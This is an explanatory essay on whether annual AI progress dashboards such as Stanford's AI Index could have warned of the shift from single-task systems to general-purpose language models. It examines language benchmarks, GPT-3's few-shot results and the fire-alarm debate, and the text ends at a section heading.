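# Would annual AI progress dashboards have warned of the shift to large language models?

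## The dashboards, the shift to language models, and what counts as a warning

An AI progress dashboard is a regularly published set of indicators meant to show how artificial intelligence is progressing. The indicators may be test scores, counts of research papers, investment in startups or the price of training a system. Several dashboards appeared between 2017 and 2021, of which the best known is Stanford University's AI Index.

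AI changed over the same years. In 2017 an AI system normally did one job, such as translating, labelling photographs or playing Go, and a team that wanted a second job done built and trained a second system. By the end of 2022 a single program could translate, summarise, answer questions and write computer code for anyone who typed a request. Here, "the transition" means this shift from single-task systems to general-purpose language models. Whether a careful reader of the dashboards could have seen it coming depends on what the dashboards contained and on what counts as a warning.

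### The early dashboards

The AI Index grew out of AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that reviews the field at long intervals. Its first review, in autumn 2016, tried to anticipate how AI would affect city life in 2030. AI100's organizers wanted more regular figures between reviews. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, the idea for the index came from Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science, who complained that people discussing AI were "flying blind" for lack of data. Shoham assembled a steering committee of Raymond Perrault from the research institute SRI International, Erik Brynjolfsson from MIT and Jack Clark from OpenAI, which later built the GPT models and ChatGPT. AI100, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Toutiao paid for the work.

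Stanford's announcement likened the index to GDP and the S&P 500. The comparison with GDP was perhaps more apt than Stanford intended, because governments use GDP to learn how large the economy was last quarter, and nobody uses it to foresee a new kind of economy.

The first edition, published in November 2017, tracked at least 18 measures. Most fell into two groups, which Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) describes as the "how much" and the "how good" of the field (HAI is the Stanford institute that houses the index). "How much" covered papers, course enrolments, startups, venture capital, job openings and media mentions. "How good" covered scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their score on a benchmark. A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so high that it no longer separates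 the best systems. The report also included an experimental "vibrancy" index that merged academic and industrial trends, a list of areas where machines approached human performance, and comments from experts.

*The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018), published in December, kept the earlier design and added more data from outside North America, patents, downloads of robot software, a leaderboard for recognising objects in images, and GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. It singled out "considerable improvement in natural language" as one of the year's interesting findings, along with the small number of women in AI classrooms. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) tracked three times as many data sets, in nine chapters on topics from conference attendance to national strategies. No edition appeared in 2020, and the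 next, in March 2021, had still more data and a wider group of outside partners. Both the 2018 and 2019 editions listed policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public as their intended readers.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American non-profit that defends civil liberties online, started a narrower tracker in 2017. EFF could find no single good source for the best results on well-specified machine-learning problems, so its staff gathered them from blog posts, specialist websites, review articles and, when those weren't enough, the original papers. They put the results in an online notebook that outside researchers could correct and extend. Of all the early dashboards, this one had the purpose closest to giving a warning. EFF's interest was mainly in policy. Its staff wanted to know which types of AI called for legal, political and safety work, and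 they wanted the people affected to anticipate risks "before they arise, rather than playing catch-up with the technology".

Papers with Code, a website for researchers that began in 2018, linked machine-learning papers to their code and collected their results into leaderboards, which volunteers could update as soon as a new paper appeared. Perrault and colleagues list its co-founder, Robert Stojnic, among the people they thank for data, advice or commentary, and the EFF had already supplied data for the first AI Index. The dashboards therefore drew partly on one another, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

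### What a language model is

A language model is a program that estimates which piece of text comes next. Given "the capital of France is", a good one puts a high probability on "Paris". The pieces, or tokens, are words and fragments of words. Training needs no human labelling, because the text supplies its own answers. The computer covers up the next token, compares the model's guess with what the writer actually wrote, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper on the first GPT model, wrote the goal as maximising

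Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where the u's are tokens, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can see, and Θ stands for the parameters.

Researchers measure error at this task with loss and perplexity. Loss is the average of −log P over the tokens of a text, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better for both. Radford and colleagues reported that their model had a perplexity of 18.4 on a collection of books, which is about what it would score if it always split its probability equally among 18 tokens, one of them correct. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to experimental results, that relates a model's loss to its size, the amount of training data or the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

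Predicting text is of little use in itself, but a program that does it well across thousands of novels has to learn grammar, many facts and something about how stories and arguments are structured. Engineers can then use that knowledge for other tasks. Pretraining is the first phase, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of general text before anyone has a particular task in mind. In the second phase, fine-tuning, engineers train the pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked favourable or unfavourable.

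Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) did this at Google with BERT, a model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. They hid 15% of the tokens in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia and trained the model to guess them. Fine-tuning took much less computation, at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors for any of their results. Every task started from the same pretrained model but still needed its own fine-tuned version and its own labelled data.

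Few-shot use removes the second phase. The user writes a few worked examples into the prompt (the text given to the model), adds a new case, and lets the model continue. For example, three English words with their French equivalents, followed by a fourth English word, can prompt the model to translate the fourth. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only an instruction. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so a new use no longer requires a data set and a training run, only a paragraph of text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could process at once. It reports that fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

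### The chronology and its three stages

The design behind all these models dates from June 2017. Earlier language systems mostly processed a sentence one word at a time and could not start on later words until they had finished the earlier ones. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) proposed the Transformer, a network that compares every word with every other in parallel and computes how much weight each should give the rest. This let them spread the work across many processors, and they trained a record-setting English–French translation model in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. The paper is about translation, with a further experiment on parsing sentences into grammatical trees, so a reader watching for general-purpose language models in the summer of 2017 would have had to recognise their main component in a translation system.

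OpenAI's first GPT followed in June 2018 and BERT in October. Both combined a Transformer with pretraining and fine-tuning, and both beat specialised systems across a range of language tests. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) says the model was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, yet could answer questions, summarise and translate in a rudimentary way without training for any of these tasks. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, and its few-shot results sometimes matched those of fine-tuned systems. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public as a conversational program built on GPT-3's successors.

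A warning about "the transition" could therefore concern any of three events:

1. Pretraining became standard in language research, in late 2018.
2. One model did many tasks from a prompt, in 2020.
3. Ordinary people took up such models in great numbers, from late 2022.

Foreseeing one of these did not mean foreseeing the next. A researcher could adopt BERT with enthusiasm in 2018 and still expect every task to need its own fine-tuned model indefinitely. That view was still respectable in 2020, when Brown and colleagues described earlier attempts at prompting as "far inferior to fine-tuning". GPT-3 existed for two and a half years before ChatGPT, so mass use must have depended on more than the ability to follow a prompt. Price, ease of use and a company's decision to release a product all contributed.

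Lead time is the time between a signal becoming public and the event it signals. The timing of the AI Index editions relative to BERT, GPT-3 and ChatGPT is as follows.

| AI Index edition | Pretraining standard (October 2018) | Many tasks from a prompt (May 2020) | Mass use (November 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 11 months before | 30 months before | 60 months before |
| December 2018 | 2 months after | 17 months before | 47 months before |
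| December 2019 | 14 months after | 5 months before | 35 months before |
| March 2021 | 29 months after | 10 months after | 20 months before |

Only the first edition came out early enough to warn of pretraining. Its compilers could draw on the Transformer paper but not on GPT or BERT. The 2018 and 2019 editions matter most for prompting. The 2021 edition could still have warned of mass use.

### A test for warnings

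A leading indicator moves before the event, a lagging indicator moves after it, and a misleading indicator points the wrong way. In hindsight, almost anything that rose in 2018 can look like a sign of what came in 2020, so a signal counts as a warning here only if it meets four conditions.

1. It was public at the time. A result in OpenAI's internal files could not have helped a reader of the AI Index.
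2. It came early enough to act on. How early that is depends on who is reading: a doctoral student can change topic in a month, while a school system or a legislature may need a year or two.
3. It pointed to this change, and not to AI progress in general.
4. It was likelier if the change was coming than if it was not.

The fourth condition matters most, and it is a matter of arithmetic. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is simple when written in odds. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the change is coming divided by the probability of seeing it if the change is not coming.

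Suppose a reader in 2018 gives the transition a 10% chance (an illustrative figure), or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns that the number of AI papers rose again. Suppose also that such a rise had a 96% chance if the transition was coming and an 80% chance if it was not, because AI was a fashionable subject either way. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the odds become 1.2 to 9 and the probability rises to about 12%. Now suppose the reader instead learns of a result that had a 50% chance if the transition was coming and a 10% chance if it was not. The ratio is 5, so the odds become 5 to 9 and the probability rises to about 36%. A rise to 12% gives nobody a reason to change plans, but a rise to 36% would justify at least a serious inquiry.

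Ten independent weak indicators, each with a ratio of 1.2, would have a combined ratio of about 6.2 and raise the 10% to 41%. But the usual activity figures are far from independent. Papers, enrolments, startups and conference attendance all rise when money and students flow into a field, so a reader who knows one learns little from the next. Tripling the number of data sets, as Perrault and colleagues did in 2019, therefore need not add much warning.

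OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 meets the first three conditions of the test: it was public, it came fifteen months before GPT-3, and it concerned exactly the ability in question, one model doing several tasks with no task-specific training. The fourth condition is harder to settle, because researchers would probably have produced some crude demonstrations of prompting even if it never became good enough to use. Suppose a reader had given prompting a 10% chance of becoming good enough. If they thought such demonstrations were half as likely in a world where it never did, the announcement would have raised that chance to 18%. If they thought them a fifth as likely, it would have risen to 36%. Both estimates were defensible in February 2019, but only the second looks natural today, which is a reason to distrust ratios that people estimate after the fact.

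### The fire-alarm debate

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no sign that advanced AI was coming would ever convince everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI (2017) posted the essay on its blog on 13 October, a month before the first AI Index. The essay is about artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with human-level ability at all kinds of tasks. That is a larger event than the shift to large language models, but much of the reasoning applies to both.

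Yudkowsky started from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those seated with two actors who feigned indifference reacted only 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's reading, people hide their worry to avoid looking foolish, then take one another's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so anyone can leave without embarrassment. He predicted that AI would produce many warning signs, all open to dispute, but no equivalent of a fire alarm.

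Part of Yudkowsky's case is historical. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people closest to the work could be that wrong, outsiders had little chance of doing better, because the timing of a breakthrough depends on what the most advanced group knows. Yudkowsky also once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, he got two answers. One was about Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Systems then scored 50 to 60%, and the panellist was sure they would not reach 80 or 90%. Within months, a new method had reached about 70%.

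The AI Index had one advantage over most outsiders. Jack Clark of OpenAI, a co-author of the GPT-3 paper, sat on its steering committee from the beginning. But his membership did not mean that what he knew would become public.

Yudkowsky's remarks on milestones are the most relevant to dashboards. He wrote that when the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that a machine could play chess without general methods. Every benchmark has this ambiguity. If a narrow trick might be enough to beat a test, a high score is nearly as likely without a general advance as with one, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1.

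Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replied four years later, when GPT-3 was already public (Grace 2021). She agreed with about half of the essay but thought it was wrong about fire alarms and wrong to suppose that people need one. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people in a group stay in their seats even though an alarm is ringing. She argued that when alarms do empty buildings, it is often because an authority expects people to leave, the noise is unbearable, or somebody was asleep. Concern normally grows gradually, as when one person asks whether anyone else smells something, a second goes to look, and the rest revise their opinions. People came to act on the ozone hole and the hazards of recombinant DNA in roughly this way, and she found no single moment of general agreement in either case.

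In her view, evidence helps most when it doesn't depend on how anxious the person citing it is. A worried person does better to point to GPT-3 than to say that AI seems frightening. A good dashboard could offer evidence of this kind.

Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about what it takes to get a group to react. If Yudkowsky is right, a dashboard could carry a signal that met all four conditions and still change nothing, because each reader would wait for the others. If Grace is right, some readers would have reacted to the same signal early and others later, and more would have reacted to a stronger one. The four conditions don't settle this disagreement, because they concern only whether the evidence was there to see, and a dashboard can meet them even if everyone ignored it.

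Another idea in Grace's reply applies to dashboards. People decide in advance, when there is no smoke and no reputation at stake, how much smoke should set off a fire alarm and what everyone should do when it rings. Shoham and colleagues, who founded the AI Index, did not attempt this. They wanted to help readers "develop intuitions about the complex field of AI", and that aim does not imply a level of any indicator at which people should act. The EFF hoped policymakers would see trouble before it arrived, but its launch post did not set such a level either.

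## Language benchmark leaderboards

GPT, BERT and GPT-3 all process text, so scores on language tests should have been the part of the dashboards most likely to move early. The AI Index charted six well-known language tests between 2018 and 2021. The charts showed fast progress, and people close to the tests said so at the time. But nearly all the scores came from systems that engineers had trained for the specific test, and the charts had no good way to show a system like GPT-3, which was scored on the same tests without that training.

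### What the tests asked

Parsing is the oldest of the six. A parser takes a sentence and works out its grammatical structure: which words form a phrase, and how the phrases fit together. Researchers compare its output with the correct structures in the Penn Treebank, whose test sentences come from the *Wall Street Journal*, and report an F1 score. F1 combines precision (P, the share of the parser's phrases that are correct) with recall (R, the share of the correct phrases that it found):

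F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a text contains 60 phrases and a parser marks 50, of which 45 are correct, its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.82.

Shoham and colleagues reported that the best parsing F1 score rose by 9 points between 2003 and 2018, or 0.6 points a year. They included parsing in the 2018 edition as a first step towards understanding language in tasks such as question answering. BERT doesn't need that step, because it takes plain text as input and learns whatever grammar it needs in pretraining. The chart therefore tracked a step that the new systems could skip, and readers would have learned very little about those systems even from a perfect score.

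For translation, the 2018 edition used BLEU, which counts how many short runs of words in a machine's translation also occur in human translations of the same text, with a penalty for output that is too short. The scores came from WMT, an annual competition in translating news, and covered English and German. The best English-to-German score in 2018 was 3.5 times the best score in 2008, but the organisers set new texts every year, which makes the years hard to compare. Scores fell in 2017, though Shoham and colleagues doubted that the systems had become worse and blamed the measure. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer that same year in a paper on translation, so the only chart on that task showed a decline in the year the Transformer appeared. Barry Haddow of the University of Edinburgh told the AI Index in 2018 that the best translation systems used Transformers, but he was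 talking about translation, and a reader would have had to guess that the same design mattered for other tasks.

ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, consists of 7,787 multiple-choice questions from American school science exams for grades 3 to 9. In one question, the test-taker must pick the most recent technology from the cellular telephone, television, the refrigerator and the airplane. Most questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The Allen Institute for AI, which runs the test, put 2,590 questions into a Challenge Set because two simple programs both got them wrong. One program searched for relevant text, and the other relied on which words tend to occur together. The remaining 5,197 form the Easy Set.

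SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests reading comprehension with more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of text from the article, and the score is again F1, this time over words. If the correct answer is "late summer 1889" and the system answers "summer 1889", its precision is 1, its recall is two thirds and its F1 is 0.8. SQuAD 2.0 adds over 50,000 questions that look answerable but aren't, so a system must also recognise when the article doesn't contain the answer.

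GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, has nine tasks, and its overall score is their average. In some tasks, a system judges whether a sentence is acceptable English or expresses a favourable opinion. In others, it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing or whether one follows from the other. GLUE's designers wanted to encourage systems that were not tailored to a single task, so its aim was closer to the shift to large language models than that of any other language test in the 2018 edition.

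A year later, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) presented *SuperGLUE*, a harder successor with eight tasks. They asked other researchers for task proposals, received about 30, and rejected those that were too easy for a BERT system or that people could not do without extensive training. Each task has equal weight in the average, so one with 250 training examples counts as much as one with 101,000.

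SuperGLUE also required every task to have public training data and an automatic score that agreed well with human judgement. The scoring rule excluded some tasks that involve writing text. Both rules were sensible for a leaderboard, but GPT-3 later stood out for writing fluent text and for doing tasks without a training set, and SuperGLUE gave no credit for either.

The AI Index changed its selection of language measures with every edition. The technical chapter of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* has no chart for parsing or BLEU. It added SuperGLUE and SQuAD, and scored commercial translation services with hLEPOR instead. Fifteen months later, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* dropped GLUE and ARC, and reported only the number of translation services, not their scores.

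| Edition | Language measures in the technical chapter |
|---|---|
| December 2018 | Parsing, BLEU, ARC, GLUE |
| December 2019 | GLUE, SuperGLUE, SQuAD, ARC, quality and number of commercial translation services |
| March 2021 | SuperGLUE, SQuAD, number of commercial translation services, GPT-3's average on 42 benchmarks |

None of the six tests appears in all three editions, so a reader could not follow scores on any one test from the arrival of BERT to the period after GPT-3. It does make sense to retire a test that the best systems can all pass.

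### BERT in the 2018 edition

The GLUE benchmark opened in May 2018, and scores rose quickly. Wang and colleagues report 63.7 for the best system that was trained on one task at a time and had no pretraining beyond single words. A system built on ELMo, a pretrained model that came before GPT and BERT, scored 66.5. The first GPT scored 72.8, and BERT scored 80.2.

The GLUE chart in the 2018 edition covered three dates. Shoham and colleagues noted that systems had already closed about half the gap between the first baseline and the human level, which they put at about 90. Next to the chart they printed a comment by Sam Bowman of New York University, whose group had developed GLUE. He said that no large community had formed around the test yet, but that BERT had been a major topic in the corridors at a recent language conference. He added that BERT had eight citations after little more than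 a month and seemed likely to become "the standard baseline to beat" on any language-understanding problem.

Bowman was right, and the comment could have helped a doctoral student choosing a topic that winter. It lagged the first stage of the transition by only two months. It was also more informative than the chart beside it, because three dates aren't enough to tell a new method from a lucky few months, while someone who had just been to the conference knew what other researchers were talking about.

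His comment did not cover the second stage. A baseline is a system that other teams try to beat, and in 2018 they did that by fine-tuning. The GLUE scores gave no sign that fine-tuning might become unnecessary.

### How long the tests lasted

Systems beat the human score on these tests within months or a couple of years. The AI Index recorded when this happened. Scores had not quite saturated by then, since the best SQuAD 1.1 systems later improved from 91.2 to 95.4.

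| Test | Start | Systems pass the human score | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | August 2016 | September 2018 | 25 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | May 2018 | March 2019 | 10 |
| GLUE | May 2018 | June 2019 | 13 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | around the turn of 2021 | about 20 |

The two versions of SQuAD are the best evidence for treating shrinking time to saturation as an early signal. According to the 2021 AI Index, scores rose from 67.8 to 91.2 on the first version and from 66.3 to 89.5 on the second. The gains were almost equal, but systems improved by 0.9 points a month on the first version and 2.3 on the second. However, SQuAD 2.0 contains all the questions of SQuAD 1.1, so teams could start with methods that already handled two thirds of the new test.

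It takes at least two intervals to see that they are shrinking, and the second ended in March 2019. That was five months after BERT, too late to warn of pretraining. The timing was better for prompting. Anyone who watched the leaderboards had 14 months before GPT-3, and a reader of the AI Index's 2019 edition had five. Perrault and colleagues listed the "remarkably rapid" progress on SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0 among that edition's highlights. The AI Index again asked Bowman, who said that researchers were now solving hard tasks "just about as fast as we can dream them up", and that the field had never been in a remotely similar position. He added that nobody had solved language understanding in a satisfying way.

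These statements were public and reasonably early, but they did not point to prompting. The top systems on these leaderboards relied on fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had kept improving and prompting had never become useful, systems would have beaten the tests about as quickly. The likelihood ratio for the second stage is therefore close to 1, however dramatic the intervals look.

SuperGLUE then broke the pattern. Google's T5, which had 11 billion parameters to BERT's roughly 300 million, scored 88.9 within five months of the launch, just short of the human 89.8. Public forecasters had expected models to close the remaining 0.9 points quickly, but it took more than a year. The chart in the 2021 AI Index shows no new record between January and December 2020, and Microsoft's DeBERTa led at 90.3 when the edition came out. By May 2020, when Brown and colleagues published GPT-3, SuperGLUE had already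 lasted longer than SQuAD 2.0, so a reader who relied on shrinking intervals would have concluded that progress in language was slowing.

The intervals also depend heavily on the estimate of human performance. If the human score on SuperGLUE had been 88, the table would show five months and the trend would look unbroken. GLUE's interval is only 13 months partly because the human estimate was lowered. In 2018 Shoham and colleagues put the human level at about 90, but Wang and colleagues used a later estimate of 87.1. The best system in July 2019 scored 88.4, above the later estimate but below the earlier one.

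The test designers' expectations were perhaps a better signal. Wang and colleagues expected that significant progress on SuperGLUE would require substantive innovations in several core areas of machine learning. They kept a task called RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, because the best systems scored 86.3%, nearly eight points below people, and they expected the rest of the gap to be hard to close. By May 2020 the best score was 92.5%, from T5. T5 was new in treating every task as text in and text out, but it still combined pretraining with fine-tuning. When people whose job is to find hard tasks underestimate a method this badly, an outsider should probably raise their own estimate of it, although the surprise here was about fine-tuned models.

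ARC scores also improved quickly. The best score on the Challenge Set rose from 27%, barely above guessing, in April 2018 to 42% by November and 67.7% by September 2019. In the 2019 highlights, Perrault and colleagues cited ARC as a reasoning task on which performance was "still lower". The level was lower, but it doesn't show the 40-point rise in 17 months, which someone looking for a warning would want to know about.

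### Quirks in the test data

Some researchers thought that the scores overstated the models' abilities. If the crowdworkers who write a test often contradict a given sentence by adding "not" or "nobody", a system can learn to look for those words and label many sentence pairs correctly without comparing the two sentences.

Brown and colleagues warn that even a nominally human-level score may exaggerate a fine-tuned model's real ability at the task, citing Gururangan and colleagues (2018). They cite McCoy and colleagues (2019) for evidence that such models can do badly on examples unlike their training data. GLUE came with a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that experts had written to test particular points of language and logic. Wang and colleagues reported that people scored 0.80 on this set and the models 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models had improved on double negatives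 but still did very badly on inferences such as the one from "nobody here owns an animal" to "nobody here owns a dog".

The 2019 AI Index repeated this caution, warning that successful models could be exploiting statistical patterns in the data and that a system might beat people on average while failing badly at some of the tasks. Bowman said that researchers could see clear weaknesses but had no clear and fair way to quantify them. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) objects that researchers had come to treat GLUE and SuperGLUE as general markers of progress, although each is a particular set of tasks in one language. This objection would apply even if the data had no quirks for models to exploit.

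These are good reasons to distrust the level of the scores, and anyone who took "above human performance" in 2019 to mean that machines understood English as well as people do was mistaken. They are weaker reasons to ignore the rise, because older systems had trained on the same data, with the same quirks, and had scored much lower. Larger models may have scored higher partly because they are better at finding quirks, and Brown and colleagues argue that the potential for this grows with a model's expressiveness. But the gains came on many tasks at once, from a common starting model, so quirks could explain them only if each data set had its own exploitable ones. Even on RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples, scores rose from about 56%, close to chance, to 86.3%. Wang and colleagues count it among the GLUE tasks that benefited most from what models had learned elsewhere. Scores also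 rose on the ARC Challenge Set, even though its makers had removed every question that simple word association could answer.

GPT-3 later provided a rough check on whether the fine-tuned scores came mostly from quirks in the test data. It was given only 32 examples of a task, which left little opportunity to learn the habits of the people who wrote it, so it should have done badly everywhere if quirks explained most of the scores. It came close to the best fine-tuned systems on some tasks but did poorly on those that involve comparing two sentences, where a crowdworker's habits are most likely to reveal the answer. The critics may have been right about sentence comparison, or GPT-3 may simply have been bad at that format, as Brown and colleagues suspected. Either way, a reader who had dismissed all the gains because of the quirks would have underestimated the progress.

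### Why GPT-3 did not top the charts

The leaderboards had already missed GPT-2. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the resulting debate as the most attention-grabbing discussion in AI governance that year. Yet ten months after the announcement, neither the technical chapter nor the highlights of the 2019 AI Index mentioned GPT-2, although the chapter discussed T5 and Facebook's RoBERTa.

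Jack Clark of OpenAI was on the steering committee, so the editors almost certainly knew about the model. They probably left it out because their charts had no place for it. Brown and colleagues give two of its scores without task-specific training: 4% on a set of factual questions, and an F1 of 55 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The CoQA score would look like a failure on a leaderboard, because it was more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned system in 2020.

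GPT-3 had the same problem at a higher level. Brown and colleagues tested it on SuperGLUE with 32 worked examples in the prompt for each task. They compared it with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, and with the best fine-tuned result for each task. The table below gives the average score where SuperGLUE uses two measures for one task.

| Task | Training examples available | GPT-3, 32 examples | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | Best fine-tuned |
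|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 9,427 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
| CB: does a text imply a statement? | 250 | 63.8 | 79.7 | 95.4 |
| COPA: pick the likelier cause or effect | 400 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| MultiRC: which answers about a paragraph are true? | 5,100 | 53.0 | 47.1 | 75.3 |
| ReCoRD: fill in the missing name in a news item | 101,000 | 90.7 | 71.7 | 92.9 |
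| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 2,500 | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| WiC: does a word have the same sense twice? | 6,000 | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |
| WSC: whom does a pronoun refer to? | 554 | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| Average | about 125,000 in all | 71.8 | 69.0 | 89.0 |

GPT-3 scored 17 points below the leaders and did no better than chance on WiC, but it narrowly beat BERT-Large. BERT-Large had trained on about 125,000 labelled examples, whereas GPT-3 was given 32 per task, or 256 across the eight tasks, about 1/490 as many. (For six of the tasks, the researchers drew a new set of 32 for each question, so the total was more than 256, but GPT-3 retained nothing from one question to the next.) In tests on a separate set of questions, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to beat BERT-Large's average.

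To see why none of this showed up on a chart, consider how the AI Index drew them. For ARC and GLUE, Shoham and colleagues explained in an appendix that they collected only scores that beat all previous submissions. Such a chart plots

B(t) = the highest score of any system published by date t

On SuperGLUE, B, the highest score so far, was 89.0 when GPT-3 appeared. GPT-3 scored 71.8, so B did not change. GPT-3's advance was almost entirely in needing fewer training examples per task, which B does not measure. B would have stayed at 89.0 even if GPT-3 had reached 71.8 with one example per task, or none.

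A small change would have made the advance visible:

B(t, n) = the highest score by date t of any system that uses at most n labelled examples per task

With no limit on n, the chart is the same as the old one. With n set to 32, the SuperGLUE chart gains a new line that reaches 71.8 in May 2020, above the earlier score of fine-tuned BERT-Large. CoQA shows the effect more clearly because GPT-2 provides an earlier point. With n set to zero, the CoQA line rises from 55 in February 2019 to 81.5 in May 2020, which narrows the gap to the best fine-tuned score of 90.7 from about 36 points to 9.

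In December 2019, before GPT-3, the zero-example line for CoQA would have had a single point, at 55, which is not enough to show a trend. But it would have shown readers that a program could do a task it had never trained for, and given them a score to check the following year. The 2019 AI Index came close to this idea. Its technical chapter ends with a list of open questions about measurement, and the first is the need to measure the efficiency of AI systems as well as their raw capabilities, because so many methods required large amounts of data or computation.

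Without such a line, the most important language model of 2020, GPT-3, could have passed for a decent entry from late 2018 on these charts. It scored 51.5% on the ARC Challenge Set with examples in the prompt, while the best system had 42% in November 2018 and 67.7% in September 2019. On the Easy Set it scored 70.1%, against 69% and 85.4% on the same dates. Its F1 of 69.8 on SQuAD 2.0 was slightly better than the best result in the paper that introduced the test in 2018, and far below the leading fine-tuned system's 93.0.

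GPT-3 did set records on other tests. It scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, the best result for any system answering the quiz from memory. It scored 82.8% on PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, against the previous best of 79.4%, although Brown and colleagues marked this result with an asterisk because some of the questions may have been in the training text. In translation from German to English, it beat the best specialised system they could find, though they suspected that stronger ones existed. The AI Index's BLEU chart had covered this direction and one other, but the Index dropped the chart five months before GPT-3 appeared. Its language charts never included TriviaQA or PIQA.

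The researchers made their own tests for some abilities because no suitable benchmark existed. They wrote ten kinds of arithmetic problem and gave GPT-3 2,000 random examples of each. It got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The next size down, a version with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only half the time and the other kinds of problem less than 10% of the time. Even someone who had tested the smaller model carefully might therefore have concluded that language models can't do arithmetic, although a model 13 times as large could do a fair amount.

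### The March 2021 edition

The next AI Index came out ten months after GPT-3. One of the chapter's highlights was that progress in language had started to outpace the tests for it. The Index devoted two pages to GPT-3 and reported that it outperformed specialised systems on some tasks but not on others. Its two examples of tasks where GPT-3 did not outperform them were SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0, the only language-understanding leaderboards that the edition charted.

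In place of a leaderboard, the editors adapted a chart from the GPT-3 paper that shows average accuracy across 42 benchmarks. The largest model scored 42.6% with only an instruction, 51.0% with one example and 57.4% with as many examples as would fit into the prompt. The chart plots accuracy against the number of parameters instead of the date. It shows that larger models do better and gain more from examples, which was useful information unlike anything in the older charts.

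The 42-test average had serious defects as an annual indicator. It combined tests of very different difficulty and gave no human score for comparison. Anyone adding a new model would have had to run all 42 tests in the same way. Brown and colleagues had warned that the average was not a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself, but the 2021 AI Index reproduced the figures without the warning.

The accompanying text gave a better indication of the shift. The editors wrote that most models until then had done a single task, so a single metric was enough to evaluate them. They did not quite say that this had changed, but they expected new benchmarks for zero-shot and few-shot performance and promised to keep tracking it. They also noted that developers kept discovering unplanned abilities, such as producing a website from a written description, and that these would be "difficult to define,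 let alone measure".

This came too late to warn of prompting, but 20 months before ChatGPT. The editors noted that GPT-3 had an unusually large number of uses, "from chatbots to computer code generation to search", and predicted that future users would find more. A school system or a legislature would have had time to act on that. But the editors gave no date, did not estimate how many people would be involved, and thought the effect on society was hard to forecast. They also noted that only a few wealthy organisations could afford to train such a model, which a reader could easily have taken to mean that few people would use one.

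## How well models predict text

The leaderboards were poorly suited to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because they ranked systems that engineers had trained specially for the tasks being tested. An older kind of score avoids this problem by measuring how well a model predicts ordinary text, which is what OpenAI trained both models to do. The EFF tracker had three such measures in 2017, but the AI Index's language charts had none in 2018, 2019 or 2021.

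### Loss, perplexity and bits per character

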